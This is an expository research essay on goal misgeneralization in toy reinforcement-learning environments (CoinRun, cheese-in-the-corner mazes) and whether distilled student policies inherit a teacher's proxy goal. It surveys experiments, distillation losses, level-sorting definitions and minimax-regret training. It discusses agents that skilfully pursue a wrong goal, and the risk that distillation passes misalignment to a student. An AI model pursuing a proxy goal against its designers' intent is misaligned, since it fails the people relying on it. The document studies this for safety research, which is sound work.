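# Testing in toy environments whether distilled students inherit a teacher's wrong goal

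## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning, the training of a computer agent by reward, can produce an agent that is skilled at the wrong task. In a standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to steer a cartoon mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When they tested the network on mazes with the cheese at random spots, the mouse ignored the cheese and competently found its way to the upper right corner.

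A second network never receives a reward. It is trained only on records of the first network steering the mouse through the corner mazes, and it learns to copy those moves. If the second network then steers a mouse through a maze where the cheese is not in the corner, will the mouse head for the corner, the cheese, or neither? The records don't determine which, because every recorded walk ends at the corner and the cheese together.

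The usual names for the two networks are teacher and student, and the usual name for this kind of training is distillation.

### Policies, rewards and levels

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In the maze game, its input is the picture on the screen and its output is a probability for each possible move. A rule that maps situations to actions in this way is called a policy. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s.

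A reward function attaches a number to each step of the game. In the maze it pays for reaching the cheese. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights by trial and error so as to raise the expected total reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, whose newer cheese maze gives the top left corner the same role, define that total as

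$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for step t, which depends on the move and on the states before and after it, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Where a policy would steer the mouse in mazes outside its training has no place in the sum. Two policies that collect the same reward in the corner mazes score the same, even if one of them would follow the cheese anywhere and the other would not.

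A level is one complete layout of walls, starting point and cheese. The levels are procedurally generated, which means a computer program creates them from random numbers. The program can create so many that an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few routes and has to learn something general about mazes. Running the agent on new mazes from the same program, with the cheese still in the corner, tests whether it has learned this. An out-of-distribution test changes the kind of level, for instance by moving the cheese.

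The intended goal is to reach the cheese, which is what the designer's reward is given for. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal because it leads to nearly the same behavior in training. A distinguishing level is a level where the two goals can lead to different behavior, and none of the corner mazes is one.

### A wrong goal, a lost skill and a wrong reward

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. The definition excludes failures caused by incompetence or by an incorrect reward.

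A capability failure is one in which the agent simply breaks down in a new setting, so competent behaviour rules it out. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both a capability failure and the pursuit of a wrong goal in one agent. The agent moves through a three-dimensional landscape and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changes from game to game. During training, a scripted partner visits the spheres correctly, and the agent learns to follow it. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they instead swapped the partner for one that always takes a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe the reward. An agent that stood still or moved at random would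 usually have scored 0 or 1. The agent's skill made the outcome worse, which is a good part of why researchers worry more about wrong goals than about lack of skill.

A correct reward rules out specification gaming, in which the designer rewards the wrong behavior and gets it. If Langosco and colleagues had rewarded their mouse for touching the corner, a mouse that went to the corner would have been doing what it was rewarded for. They rewarded it for reaching the cheese, which was correct on every training level, but those levels didn't determine whether the agent would learn to seek the cheese or the corner.

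Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn a wrong goal only if two conditions hold. The training levels must vary enough to teach a robust skill, and some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not later. Even then, the outcome depends on inductive bias, the leaning of a network and its training method toward some solutions over others that fit equally well. They expect a proxy to win when it rests on simpler features than the intended goal or brings reward more often. For example, a position on the screen may well be easier to learn than a small drawing of cheese. The student has inductive biases too, which will complicate the question of whether it inherits the teacher's goal a good deal.

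Here, "goal" describes behavior. Under the definition that Shah and colleagues use, behavior is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally or desires it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point with a chess program, which steers reliably toward checkmate whatever its opponent does. Nobody needs to assume that the program wants to win. So "the mouse pursues the corner" means that it reaches the corner from many starting points, in wall layouts it has not encountered before. Other descriptions may fit the same paths, and "go up and right wherever the walls allow" fits a fair number of them.

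### Two ways to imitate

According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), the main objective of imitation learning is to replicate an expert's behavior, and the method does not generally aim to outperform the expert. In practice, one lets the teacher play, records the states $s_1, \dots, s_n$ it visits, and trains the student to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the student's outputs match the teacher's on those states.

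Behavior cloning uses only the moves that the teacher made. With $a_i$ for the action taken in state $s_i$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the student's policy with weights θ, the loss is the negative log-likelihood

$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Each term is zero when the student gives the recorded move a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability falls toward 0. The recorded moves are hard labels, which give one answer per state and don't show how close the other moves came to being chosen.

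Policy distillation usually keeps that information. Its targets are the teacher's full action probabilities, or soft labels, and its loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With $\pi_T$ for the teacher's policy,

$$L_{\text{PD}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{a} \pi_T(a \mid s_i) \, \log \frac{\pi_T(a \mid s_i)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s_i)}$$

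The inner sum runs over all possible moves and is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Some researchers swap the two policies in this formula, or use cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence above by an amount that doesn't depend on the student.

Suppose that at some junction the teacher gives "up" a probability of 0.7, "right" 0.2, and "left" and "down" 0.05 each, and that it goes up. A student that swaps the probabilities of "right" and "left" has a behavior cloning loss of about 0.36 on that move, the same as a perfect copy of the teacher. Its KL divergence from the teacher is about 0.21, while the perfect copy's is zero. The gap between the methods narrows if the teacher samples its moves from its own probabilities and passes the junction thousands of times, because the frequencies of the recorded moves then approach the soft labels. More data will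 not narrow the gap if the record holds only the teacher's top choice.

Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, compared the two losses on four Atari video games. For the KL loss, they turned the teacher's estimates of each action's future score into probabilities. For the other loss, they kept only the highest-rated action. The students had the same architecture as the teachers, and testing began from positions that human players had reached. The KL students did better on all four games. On Breakout they reached 94.7% of the teacher's score, against 77.6% for students trained on the single best action. On Q\*bert both kinds of student beat the teacher, with 155.0% of its score for the KL students and 147.6% for the others. Rusu and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a teacher is rarely optimal, so training on its top choice alone can amplify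 the noise in what it learned.

*How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) starts from earlier findings that a distilled policy sometimes outperforms its teacher in environments that neither encountered in training. This is odd if we think of the student as a copy. Evidently, a student that matches its teacher on one set of states can still behave differently on others.

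Both losses add up errors only over recorded states. Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues point out in *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) that a nearly deterministic teacher visits only a small part of the possible states, even if it has learned what to do in many others, and that a student trained on the teacher's own trajectories gets no chance to reproduce what the teacher learned about the rest. The maze teacher has some response to cheese in the middle of the board, but its trajectories through corner mazes never include it. An experimenter could record the teacher's probabilities in mazes with the cheese moved, since soft labels are available for any state. But training on those labels would show the student the wrong goal directly, and seeing the student repeat it would then reveal little.

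A student can also fail simply because its mistakes compound. A small mistake can take it to a position that appears nowhere in the records, where another mistake is more likely. Low imitation error therefore does not guarantee success once the student acts for itself, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes in its review of behavior cloning. If a student gets lost in every new maze, that is a capability failure, and its walks are no evidence about its goals.

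### Where the student might go

Suppose the student can find its way through new mazes with the cheese in the corner. We then need to distinguish three outcomes when the cheese moves.

One possibility is goal inheritance, in which the student passes the cheese and heads for the upper right corner, even when the walls force an unfamiliar route with long detours down or to the left. The term also implies that the student goes to the corner because of the teacher it imitated. A student of the same design that had imitated a cheese-seeking teacher would have gone to the cheese.

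In surface copying, the student imitates the teacher's moves without inheriting its goal. Any walk that ends in the upper right corner contains at least as many steps up as down, and at least as many to the right as to the left. A student could therefore match a large share of the recorded moves by favoring those two directions and repeating the turns that usually follow certain wall patterns. In an ordinary maze with the cheese moved, such a student may also reach the corner and look just like one that has inherited the goal. The two behave differently only when reaching the corner requires unfamiliar moves. The surface copier should then run into dead ends or turn back and forth, while a student with the teacher's goal should still reach the corner.

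The student may also generalize in its own way, since the recorded walks fit several destinations and its inductive biases could favor any of them. If they favor the cheese, imitation will have corrected the teacher's error by accident. They could also favor a destination that the designer didn't intend and the teacher didn't learn. If they favor the corner, the result will be hard to interpret. Networks of this design might tend to learn positions whatever the source of the walks, and then the student would go to the corner for the same reason as the teacher, without having inherited the goal.

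Hard labels from corner mazes alone probably can't distinguish these causes. In a maze with a single route to the corner, an ideal corner-seeker and an ideal cheese-seeker make identical moves, so their students would train on identical data. Soft labels might carry more information, because two teachers that agree on the best move can still rate the other moves differently. Those differences might reflect the teacher's goal, but this has to be tested by experiment.

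### Why the answer matters

Researchers would like to know whether a system must itself be trained on reward to pursue goals, or whether imitating a reward-trained system is enough. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a long argument about the dangers of goal-directed AI, treats reward maximization and the imitation of humans as two separate routes to misaligned agents. A student of a reward-trained teacher fits neither route exactly, because it imitates a product of reward training. The question matters in practice because distilling what a model learned by reinforcement learning costs far less than the reinforcement learning did, according to *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research on whether distillation could also remove a model's bad tendencies. The essay allows that a student might merely predict what a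 goal-pursuing agent would do, and generalize differently from that agent in some new settings. It also considers it plausible that the teacher's outputs carry enough information for training to give the student much the same inner structure, faults included, even when no single recorded action is bad. If students usually do inherit this structure, replacing a suspect agent with its student improves safety very little. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) still treats whether a teacher's misalignment will pass to its student as an open question.

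## CoinRun: an agent that runs right and ignores the coin

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to collect a single coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well trained agents cope with new levels. Each level has obstacles, some of them moving, and an attempt ends when the agent touches one, when it reaches the coin, or after 1,000 steps. In the original design the coin is always at the far right, so collecting it also means finishing the level.

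Langosco and colleagues used this coincidence to separate two goals. They published the results at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning and described them as the first explicit experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization.

### Training and results

In Langosco and colleagues' version, the agent gets a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other rewards. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. For testing, they moved it to a random spot that the agent could reach.

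They trained the agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. PPO trains two parts together. The actor is the policy, which picks the moves. The critic estimates V(s), the total discounted reward that the agent can still expect from state s. After each step, training compares what happened with what the critic had predicted:

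$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the step, and γ is the discount factor, which Langosco and colleagues set to 0.999. When δ is positive, the step turned out better than predicted, so training makes that move more likely, and a negative δ makes it less likely. In practice, PPO combines these differences over many steps and limits how far one update can change the policy. After training, the critic is no longer used, because the actor alone chooses the moves.

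Neither the actor nor the critic needs to recognize the coin to do well on the training levels. The critic can predict the reward from how close the end wall is, and the actor will always hit the coin if it keeps moving right and survives the obstacles.

On the test levels, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right end. Langosco and colleagues consistently observed this when they repeated the training from different random starting points. Their conference slides show how different a capability failure looks in the same game, using an agent whose view of the screen they corrupted by changing the contrast.

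Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with V-MPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, in place of PPO, and gave the agent's network a memory, which the original lacked. They averaged the results over 10 training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes. The agent again ran to the end and typically ignored the coin, so the wrong goal is not specific to PPO or to agents without memory.

This failure is easy to prevent. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different shares of levels in which the coin was placed at random. When the share was just 2%, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end far less often, and larger shares helped further. If these runs used the usual 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels. Probably fewer than that helped the agents learn the difference between getting the coin and running right, since a randomly placed coin sometimes lies in the path of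 an agent that only runs right. The share needed is specific to this game and training method, and is different for mazes.

Shah and colleagues also tried placing the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of every training level. The resulting agent collected coins anywhere in a level, even though it had never trained with a coin in the first 80%. Apparently, separating the coin from the end wall by a short distance was enough for the agent to learn to collect the coin.

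Training a CoinRun teacher to have a wrong goal therefore requires strict control of its training levels. If the coin is placed randomly in a few of them, the teacher may learn to seek the coin, and its students will have no wrong goal to inherit.

### Coins hit by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. To account for this, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy would miss the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Even their agent trained without any randomly placed coins missed it somewhat less often than that, so the coin may have slightly attracted the agent, although the agent usually ran past it. Shah and colleagues found no clear sign of such an attraction. Their agent earned nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it collected coins only by running into them on its way to the end.

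A later test shows how often an agent can get the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and ran it on 50,000 new ones with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right, ignoring the screen, got the coin 55.50% of the time.

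Without the second number, a 59% success rate would look like that of a mediocre coin-seeker. The choice of test levels can't explain the remaining 3.63 points, because with 50,000 levels the agent's rate is accurate to within about half a point. But the agent could gain those points without any interest in the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent avoids monsters and lava better, and so survives long enough to hit more coins. They also show it jumping endlessly against the right wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

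Their crude program is a weaker control than the invisible coin because it differs from the trained agent in skill as well as in what it responds to. When the coin is invisible, the same agent plays with the same skill, and the only difference is that it can't see the coin. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the 2022 experiment used a different baseline, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

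The definition of goal misgeneralization also lacks an agreed baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' formal one requires low reward on the test levels but never specifies what counts as low.

A test of students needs the invisible-coin baseline for the same reason. Suppose a teacher gets the coin on 59% of test levels and its student on 50%. The student might be avoiding the coin, or it might be dying before it reaches the coin's position. To find out, an experimenter can run the student again on the same levels with the coin in place but invisible. If the student again gets the coin on 50% of levels, seeing the coin makes no difference to it, and lost skill could well explain the gap. If it gets the coin on only 35%, the visible coin attracts it, even though it collects fewer coins than the teacher. Each student needs its own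 baseline because a student that jumps less often than the teacher, for instance, will hit different coins by accident.

Such differences have to show up within a fairly narrow range. Armstrong and colleagues also tested ACE, a proprietary method from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, that works out several possible reward functions and lets a person choose between them. After further training toward the coin, the ACE agent got it on only 71.70% of levels, 16.20 points above the crude program. Because the company tested its own method, the figure is best taken as a rough indication of what a coin-seeking agent can score.

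### Two parts with two different proxies

Langosco and colleagues tested the actor and critic separately and found that they had learned different proxies, even though the critic's estimates guide the actor's training.

The critic assigned values to 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its average value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The presence of the coin made no significant difference at any stage, including the end, where the coin had always been during training.

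Langosco and colleagues also computed attribution maps, which show how strongly the critic's output would respond to a small change in each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they caution that the maps alone don't show whether the coin matters somewhat. The comparison of images is stronger evidence because it varies the coin's presence directly.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) uses a similar method to examine a PPO critic in Crafter, a game where the agent gathers raw materials and tools. The method is to change one thing in a state and hold everything else fixed. The critic's estimates depended heavily on the agent's inventory, which measures progress through the episode. The end wall in CoinRun may well be the same kind of cue to progress.

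To test the actor, Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the end wall. An actor that moved toward the states with the critic's highest value estimates would stop at the wall, or come back to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept moving right.

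A sample of 114 is large enough to rule out anything more than occasional stopping. If the agent stopped at the wall 2.6% of the time, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing 114 times without stopping.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value being at the wall, and they attribute the split to different inductive biases in the two parts. The training procedure suggests how this split can persist. The critic influences the actor only through the δ values on steps the agent takes, and no training step led beyond the wall, because the coin ended every successful episode in front of it. Any low values the critic would have assigned to the far side therefore could not train the actor to avoid it.

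### Is "move right" the right description?

Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals, such as heading for a tall wall that faces left, might explain the same behavior. They regard the permeable wall as evidence that the agent's goal is "move right" rather than "move to the wall".

The experiment shows that the actor doesn't treat the wall as a place to stay, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that the actor wants to reach the wall once. An agent with that goal would have achieved it on contact, and its training would have given it no guidance about what to do next. Armstrong and colleagues describe the proxy as a reward for first getting to the right end of the level, and an agent pursuing that reward could also run on through the wall. Distinguishing this goal from a tendency to run right would require levels in which the way to the wall leads left.

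A more basic doubt is whether the agent has a goal at all or merely a habit of pressing "right". The formal definition from 2022 has a test for this. It compares two explanations of a path τ through the game:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first is the probability of the path if an agent pursues one of many possible reward functions R. The second is its probability under one of many devices d, which are fixed rules that turn observations into moves without regard to reward. The weights η measure how plausible each reward function or device is beforehand. A policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns low reward on the test levels and the first probability is higher on average than the second.

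Langosco and colleagues computed both probabilities for paths they generated on a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation correctly classed paths to the goal's old location as goal-directed, and paths that wandered at random until they hit a familiar route as not goal-directed. The team did not do the same for CoinRun, and they note that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. This leaves open whether the CoinRun agent is goal-directed, because "always press right" is a simple rule that would count as a device. The best evidence that the agent does more than follow this rule is its skill at getting past obstacles, which requires different moves on every level.

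A description of a goal is also more credible if it predicts behavior in situations that weren't used to choose it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on agents trained to find an object of a particular shape and color in a maze. They offered each agent pairs of other objects and scored every object using some of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Descriptions of the CoinRun agent's goal have been tested in fewer situations, chiefly the moved coin, the invisible coin and the permeable wall. "Moves right and avoids obstacles" fits the behavior in all of them well, but a similar description might too.

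### What a student could take over

Behavior cloning and standard policy distillation use only the actor's output. Weltevrede and colleagues list the critic's estimates among the additional information that some versions of distillation supply. A student could therefore learn the actor's tendency to move right without learning the critic's preference for the wall. This is an inference from how distillation works, since the CoinRun experiments included no students.

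This inference is limited because the teacher's action probabilities may already reflect some of the critic's influence. The actor and critic share the layers that process the image, and the critic guided the actor throughout training. The student could also acquire the critic's proxy more directly if an experimenter copied the teacher's weights, added the value function to the student's training targets, or continued training the student on reward with the old critic.

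A student could learn to go to the wall even without the critic. Every successful run it imitates ends there, so "go to the wall and stay" fits the records as well as "keep moving right" does. If a student stopped at a permeable wall that its teacher always ran through, the most likely explanation would be the student's own way of generalizing, so the permeable wall is a useful test for students too.

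There is also some evidence that the teacher's action probabilities give little sign that anything is out of place when it comes across a misplaced coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, take over whenever a standard CoinRun agent was unusually uncertain about its next move. The takeovers happened mostly at the far right wall, where the expected coin was missing, and rarely when the standard agent came across the coin in the middle of a level.

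Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the second agent should take over. One received the full screen, and it called on the second agent 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's last layer before the output. It called on the second agent 6.1% of the time with the coin and 13.4% without, and it seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the first agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

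That claim may be too strong. The second controller also performed very well, so it had little need to extract any faint trace of the coin. But if the claim is broadly right, soft labels from such a teacher would carry almost no information about the coin, even on levels where the coin has moved. Any tendency to pursue the coin would have to come from the student's own learning.

A drawback of using CoinRun to study inheritance is that the teacher's proxy goal closely resembles a habit of moving right. On easy levels, a student that had inherited the goal and one that had only copied the teacher's surface behavior would both run right. The two are easier to distinguish in mazes, where reaching a goal can require detours.

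## Cheese mazes: levels sorted by whether two goals part

In a maze, an agent that always presses "up" and "right" soon runs into a dead end, so one that still reaches the upper right corner is doing more than repeating those two moves. Researchers can also identify the mazes where reaching the corner and reaching the cheese require different moves, and include them in training in any proportion. This makes mazes useful for studying what a student could learn about a teacher's goal from the teacher's moves.

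### Corners, colors and mixed goals

Langosco and colleagues built their corner maze from an existing game that puts the cheese at a random spot. The game lays out its walls with Kruskal's algorithm, which connects squares one pair at a time and never closes a loop, so there is exactly one route without backtracking from the mouse to any other square.

After training agents with the cheese exactly in the corner, the researchers weakened the link between reaching the cheese and reaching the corner by placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner. They varied the region from size 1 to size 16. The larger the region, the more reward an agent loses in training if it walks to the corner and ignores the cheese. Agents trained with larger regions got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

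At least one of these agents does not simply go to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in a 5-by-5 region. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at a fork, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy using only three distances in the maze, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close to the fork. They conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

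They also found that 11 of the 128 grids of internal values about halfway through the network track the cheese's position. By raising a single value in one of these grids, out of 32,768 values at that depth, they could often send the mouse toward a spot they chose. The CoinRun agent may not represent the coin internally at all. The difference may come from training, where the cheese's exact position within the 5-by-5 region mattered, while the coin was always in the same place.

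A student of such a teacher needs to be compared with it maze by maze. Two agents that each reach the cheese in 71.4% of mazes, but for unrelated reasons, would have the same outcome in about 59% of them. A student that had inherited the teacher's mixture of goals should match the teacher's outcomes much more often than that.

Langosco and colleagues used another maze to test which feature of an object an agent pursues. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting runs where the only way to the gem led through the line. With so few runs, the figure is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way.

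Later work suggests that this preference for color comes partly from how the game draws its objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the game shrinks the picture before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. They redrew the objects, simplified the maze to 5 by 5 squares, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and its training levels. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference.

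When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, but others still preferred the gem. On a screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow object through either color channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the split to the choice of channel, which can change with the seed alone. In a later round with black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. They had expected a stronger relationship, so the choice of channel probably explains only part of the split.

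In Brown and Young's mazes, agents tended to pursue objects that shared the training goal's shape more than objects that shared its color, so evidently agents do not always favor color.

Given these results, testing one teacher and one student provides only weak evidence about inheritance. If two agents with identical training on reward can end up with different preferences because of their seeds, so can two students of the same teacher. A student's earlier training could matter too. After Brown and Young trained agents toward one object and then toward another, the agents still valued features of the first object, even those the second lacked. A student that starts from an already trained network may therefore have preferences that didn't come from its teacher, so a student that starts from random weights is easier to interpret.

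### A formal way to sort levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned the idea of a distinguishing level into a definition. Let R be the intended goal and R̃ the proxy goal, both written as reward functions, and let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy π on level θ under R. The level is non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

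The left side is the set of optimal policies for the proxy goal, and the right side is the set of optimal policies for the intended goal. On such a level, an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly without losing any reward, so training on reward doesn't push it to change.

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best intended return by more than a constant C. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add the word "possibly" because other policies that are just as good for the proxy may do better on the intended goal, such as touching the corner and then fetching the cheese. If C is zero, every level belongs to one class or the other. If C is larger, some levels belong to neither, because pursuing the proxy loses some reward but never more than C.

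The move from training to testing then changes the proportion of C-distinguishing levels from α to a larger share β. The most concerning case has α close to 0 and β close to 1.

Their Theorem 1 covers nearly optimal agents, since real training never finds the perfect policy. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy within ε of the best average return. If α is at most ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy perfectly on the test levels and falls short of the best intended return there by more than βC.

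To prove this, take a policy that pursues the proxy on every level, and on distinguishing levels does so in one of the ways that cost more than C. On the non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, by definition. On the others it can lose at most 1 per level, and they make up only a share α of training. With π\* for a policy that is optimal for the intended goal, and both returns averaged over the training levels,

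$$V^R(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) \ge V^R(\pi^*) - \alpha \ge V^R(\pi^*) - \varepsilon$$

The same policy loses more than C on a share β of the test levels, so the shortfall is more than βC.

Suppose training gets within 0.01 of the best return and one level in 200 is distinguishing (α = 0.005). An agent could get no reward on any distinguishing level and still count as fully trained. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether training produces such a policy depends on inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of the theory and examine by experiment.

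### Mazes with an adjustable share of distinguishing levels

Cheese in the Corner, their version of the corner maze, has 13 by 13 squares inside a border of walls, or 15 by 15 in total. Each inner square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The agent's input is three grids of yes-or-no values marking the walls, the mouse and the cheese, rather than a picture, so color channels and shrunken images can't affect the result. An attempt ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, which earns a reward of 1, or after 128 steps.

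One program generates levels with the cheese in the top left corner, and another puts the cheese on any free square. Each training level comes from the second program with probability α. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and included 0 and 1 for comparison. Their ordinary training method ran PPO for 200 million steps on newly generated levels. They tested the agents on levels from the second program.

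The agents misgeneralized until α reached about 10%. If each of the 256 parallel copies of the game received a new level for every round of training, an agent went through about 1.6 million levels. At α = 1%, about 16,000 of those were distinguishing levels, with the cheese at a random spot. Apparently that was too few to keep the agents from learning to go to the corner, although a 2% share prevented most of the failures in CoinRun.

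Lack of skill did not cause the failures. Agents at every α did well on levels with the cheese in the corner. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored the test levels as if the corner were the goal, the agents that had missed the cheese scored well.

The change from one goal to the other is also gradual. One agent from each training setup was tested with the cheese in 122 different positions, while the maze's walls and starting point stayed fixed. With a higher α, the agents reached the cheese in more positions, but some had blind spots. Running the same test on a teacher and its student would show whether the student shares its teacher's blind spots. Shared blind spots would be hard to explain by a general preference for corners.

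Cheese on a Dish replaces the corner with a dish. On non-distinguishing levels, the cheese lies on the dish, and on distinguishing levels the two are usually in different places. The mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese, and the attempt ends when it reaches either the cheese or the dish. Ordinary training was robust when α was about 1% or higher. At 0.1%, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish if training continued beyond 200 million steps, but at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps brought little improvement.

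Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish in six identical grids of the input and the cheese in only one, which makes the dish easier to learn. With one grid each, the dish would have no such advantage. Ordinary training was fairly robust with a single dish grid, even at small α, and extra grids made it much more likely to misgeneralize. The number of grids therefore controls the inductive bias, and an experimenter could set it differently for a teacher and a student. If a student still went for the dish when its input favored the cheese, its own bias would be an unlikely explanation.

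A corner preference can also be a passing stage in training. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a grid where the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of attempts and anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Next it headed reliably for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Elliott and colleagues explain these stages by a trade-off that favors simpler policies early in training and more complex ones later. Copies of the network saved at different stages could serve as teachers with the same architecture but different goals, though the early ones would probably also be less skilled.

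Minimax-regret training can produce a skilled teacher with the intended goal. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more of these levels until it learns to seek the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the ideal solution is also within ε of the best return on the test levels, whatever α is. The practical methods fall short of this ideal, partly because they must estimate regret and partly because the adversary may rarely find a distinguishing level. Still, all the regret-based methods they tested produced cheese-seeking agents in Cheese in the Corner at α = 1%, where ordinary training did not.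 The strongest method creates variants of useful levels and knows the best possible return on each, and it worked well at every positive α they tried. Ordinary training at α = 100% also produces a cheese-seeker that does well on corner levels, but it uses a very different set of mazes from those used to train the corner-seeking teacher.

### What a teacher's moves reveal about its goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained all their agents on reward, so the following argument about students is an inference from the paper's definitions, not an experimental result.

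Imagine an ideal observer who knows how a corner-seeking teacher and a cheese-seeking teacher would act in every state. The observer receives a record D of states $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and moves $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and has to work out which teacher made it. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{corner} \mid D)}{P(\text{cheese} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{corner})}{P(\text{cheese})} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{corner}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{cheese}}(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

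The first fraction on the right is the odds before the observer sees the record. Each further factor is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a recorded move is under the two policies. The maze responds to a move in the same way for both teachers, so its response cancels out.

If both teachers act alike on non-distinguishing levels, every factor is 1 there, so even a million recorded walks leave the odds unchanged. Hard labels from these levels carry no evidence about the teacher's goal. Langosco and colleagues point to a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behavior. Some reward functions can't be told apart until the agent meets a situation where their best actions differ.

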